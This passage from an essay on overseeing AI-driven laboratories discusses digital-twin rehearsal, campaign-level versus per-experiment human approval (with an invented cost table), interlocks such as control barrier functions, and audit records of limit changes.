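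As 王 describes it, the November policy regulates purchases and has no rules about who, or what, may run experiments in a cloud laboratory. Workplace-safety law still protects the staff there. Cloud laboratories say they review every scheduled experiment and can reject any that looks dangerous or illegal, but this is a company's own check, as DNA screening was before November. An explicit rule for experiments that a program submits would be better, including a requirement to name a person responsible for them.

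### Rehearsal in a simulated laboratory

*Safe-SDL* recommends running each plan on a digital twin, a software copy of the laboratory, before the real machines move. Its procedure goes as follows:

1. The planning software submits a request.
2. The system reserves the equipment and records its current state.
3. The digital twin runs the plan.
4. Software compares the simulated result with the laboratory's limits.
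5. The machines carry out the plan while sensors monitor them.
6. The system confirms that the laboratory ended up in the expected state.

If any step fails, the system stops and restores the earlier state. Databases work similarly, so a bank transfer either happens completely or not at all. The comparison holds for steps 1 to 4, when nothing physical has happened yet. After that, the software can still release a heater it had reserved, but it can't unmix two liquids.

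Rehearsal is particularly good at catching faulty new procedures. A digital twin could show that two robot arms would collide or that a tube would overflow. It can't show that a mixture will explode unless somebody has given it the right chemistry, which nobody can do for a really new mixture. *ChemDeduce* (2026) tests language models in a simulated, text-only chemistry laboratory and states that such a test doesn't replace expert supervision or an institution's safety review.

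A simulation can also test how the agent behaves. Once the instrument had analysed all 28 dye reactions, Liu and colleagues reran the agent with a simulator that returned the stored results, setting a different limit on the number of measurements each time. Under tight limits, the agent typically reached the best reaction at about its seventh measurement. When it was free to measure all 28, it worked through the plate in order and reached the best one at the 21st. That was a single run, but it suggests that setting a limit may also change how the agent searches.

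### What should a person approve?

Liu and colleagues used campaign approval, in which a researcher approved the objective, method, samples and maximum number of measurements, and separately switched the agent on. The agent then needed no permission for individual measurements within those limits. During one stretch of nearly eight and a half hours without a message from the researcher, it submitted 13 samples and analysed 16 results. If every measurement had needed approval, someone would have had to answer 13 requests in that time.

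A hypothetical laboratory has 20 reagents and plans to run 1,200 ten-minute experiments, one after another. During the work, the software requests six more reagents. A safety reviewer needs five minutes to check an experiment, or one minute to check whether two reagents are dangerous together. The reviewer works eight hours a day, while the machines can run day and night.

| Invented figures | Approve each experiment | Approve the campaign once | Approve the campaign and each extension |
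|---|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer checks | 1,200 experiments | 190 pairs of reagents | 325 pairs of reagents |
| Reviewer's time | 100 hours | 3 hours 10 minutes | 5 hours 25 minutes |
| Time to run the experiments | 37.5 working days | 8.3 days | 11.3 days |
| The six extra reagents | Available | Not available | Available after review |

The figure of 11.3 days is based on the loop stopping for 12 hours each time it requests a reagent. It would lose less time if it kept working with the old list while it waited.

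Approving each experiment takes more than four times as long as approving the campaign, which removes much of the reason for having a loop. One advantage is that the reviewer sees the whole mixture and the latest results, and might notice a danger that arises only when three reagents are combined. Checking all 2,600 sets of three from the 26 reagents in advance would take 43 hours at the same speed. But a reviewer who has approved several hundred harmless mixtures may stop reading them carefully. When the reviewer does reject a mixture, it makes sense to turn the reason into a rule for all later experiments.

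Campaign approval suits new settings as long as the approved list is specific. If the reviewer had approved "any reagent on sale", all six extra reagents would have arrived without anyone checking the 135 new pairs.

When reviewers approve extensions, they spend their time on what the first review no longer covers, which is mainly new means. New procedures are harder to classify. One reasonable rule would let the loop rearrange harmless steps freely but require a new approval for any untried sequence that involves heat, pressure or living organisms. I think the arrangement in the third column is best for most laboratories, and that only the few laboratories where the worst outcome would be severe should require approval of each experiment.

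Any limit may exclude a discovery. In the invented example, a single campaign approval rules out everything the six extra reagents could have made. Liu and colleagues' replays give real figures for a different limit, the number of measurements. The agent never identified the best reaction with one or two measurements, but did so in two runs out of three with four, and in every run with eight or more. A limit of two would have been cheaper, but it would have led to a less effective way to make a dye. In medicine, such a limit could lead to a missed treatment.

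This is a good argument for making extensions easy to request. It is a weaker argument for granting more freedom at the start, because people can add a reagent later but can't reverse an accident.

### Interlocks and records

Even a plan that a person has approved can go wrong on the bench. An interlock is a device or simple program that blocks a physical action regardless of the command, such as one that keeps a centrifuge from spinning while its lid is open.

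*Safe-SDL* recommends a more flexible kind, called a control barrier function. It measures how far the laboratory is from a limit, and allows slower and slower movement towards the limit as the distance shrinks. If h is the distance, the rule can be

rate of change of h ≥ −γh

where people choose the constant γ. For a heater with a limit of 80 °C, h is 80 minus the temperature. If γ is 0.1 per minute, the heater may warm the sample by 2 °C per minute at 60 °C, by 0.5 °C per minute at 75 °C, and not at all at 80 °C. If the software asks for 3 °C per minute at 60 °C, the controller gives it 2, the closest safe value.

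An interlock doesn't have to detect whether a setting, procedure or means is new, which makes it a valuable last defence. But its guarantee depends on a working sensor and enough control over what the sensor measures. If a reaction produces its own heat, switching off the heater may not stop the temperature from rising. People also have to test emergency controls before relying on them. Liu and colleagues' system has an emergency stop, but they report never trying it during the physical campaign.

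Records let people find out afterwards what went wrong and who allowed it, but they can't stop an experiment. King's requirements for AI scientists include accountability and complete provenance, a full history of where each result came from. Liu and colleagues' system stores every tool call with its result, but it attributes actions to the owner of a project's online workspace. Several researchers may share a workspace, so the log may not identify who made a decision.

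The same campaign shows why changes to the limits need their own records. About 20 minutes after approving a maximum of 20 measurements, the researcher asked for every sample to be measured and raised the maximum to 30. The software could not amend an approved campaign, so the new number went into the campaign record outside the approval step. The researcher was entitled to ask for more, and the campaign used only 20 measurements. But someone who saw only the number 30 in the log would wrongly conclude that it had been approved at the start. The log should also show the old limit, when it was changed, who changed it and why.
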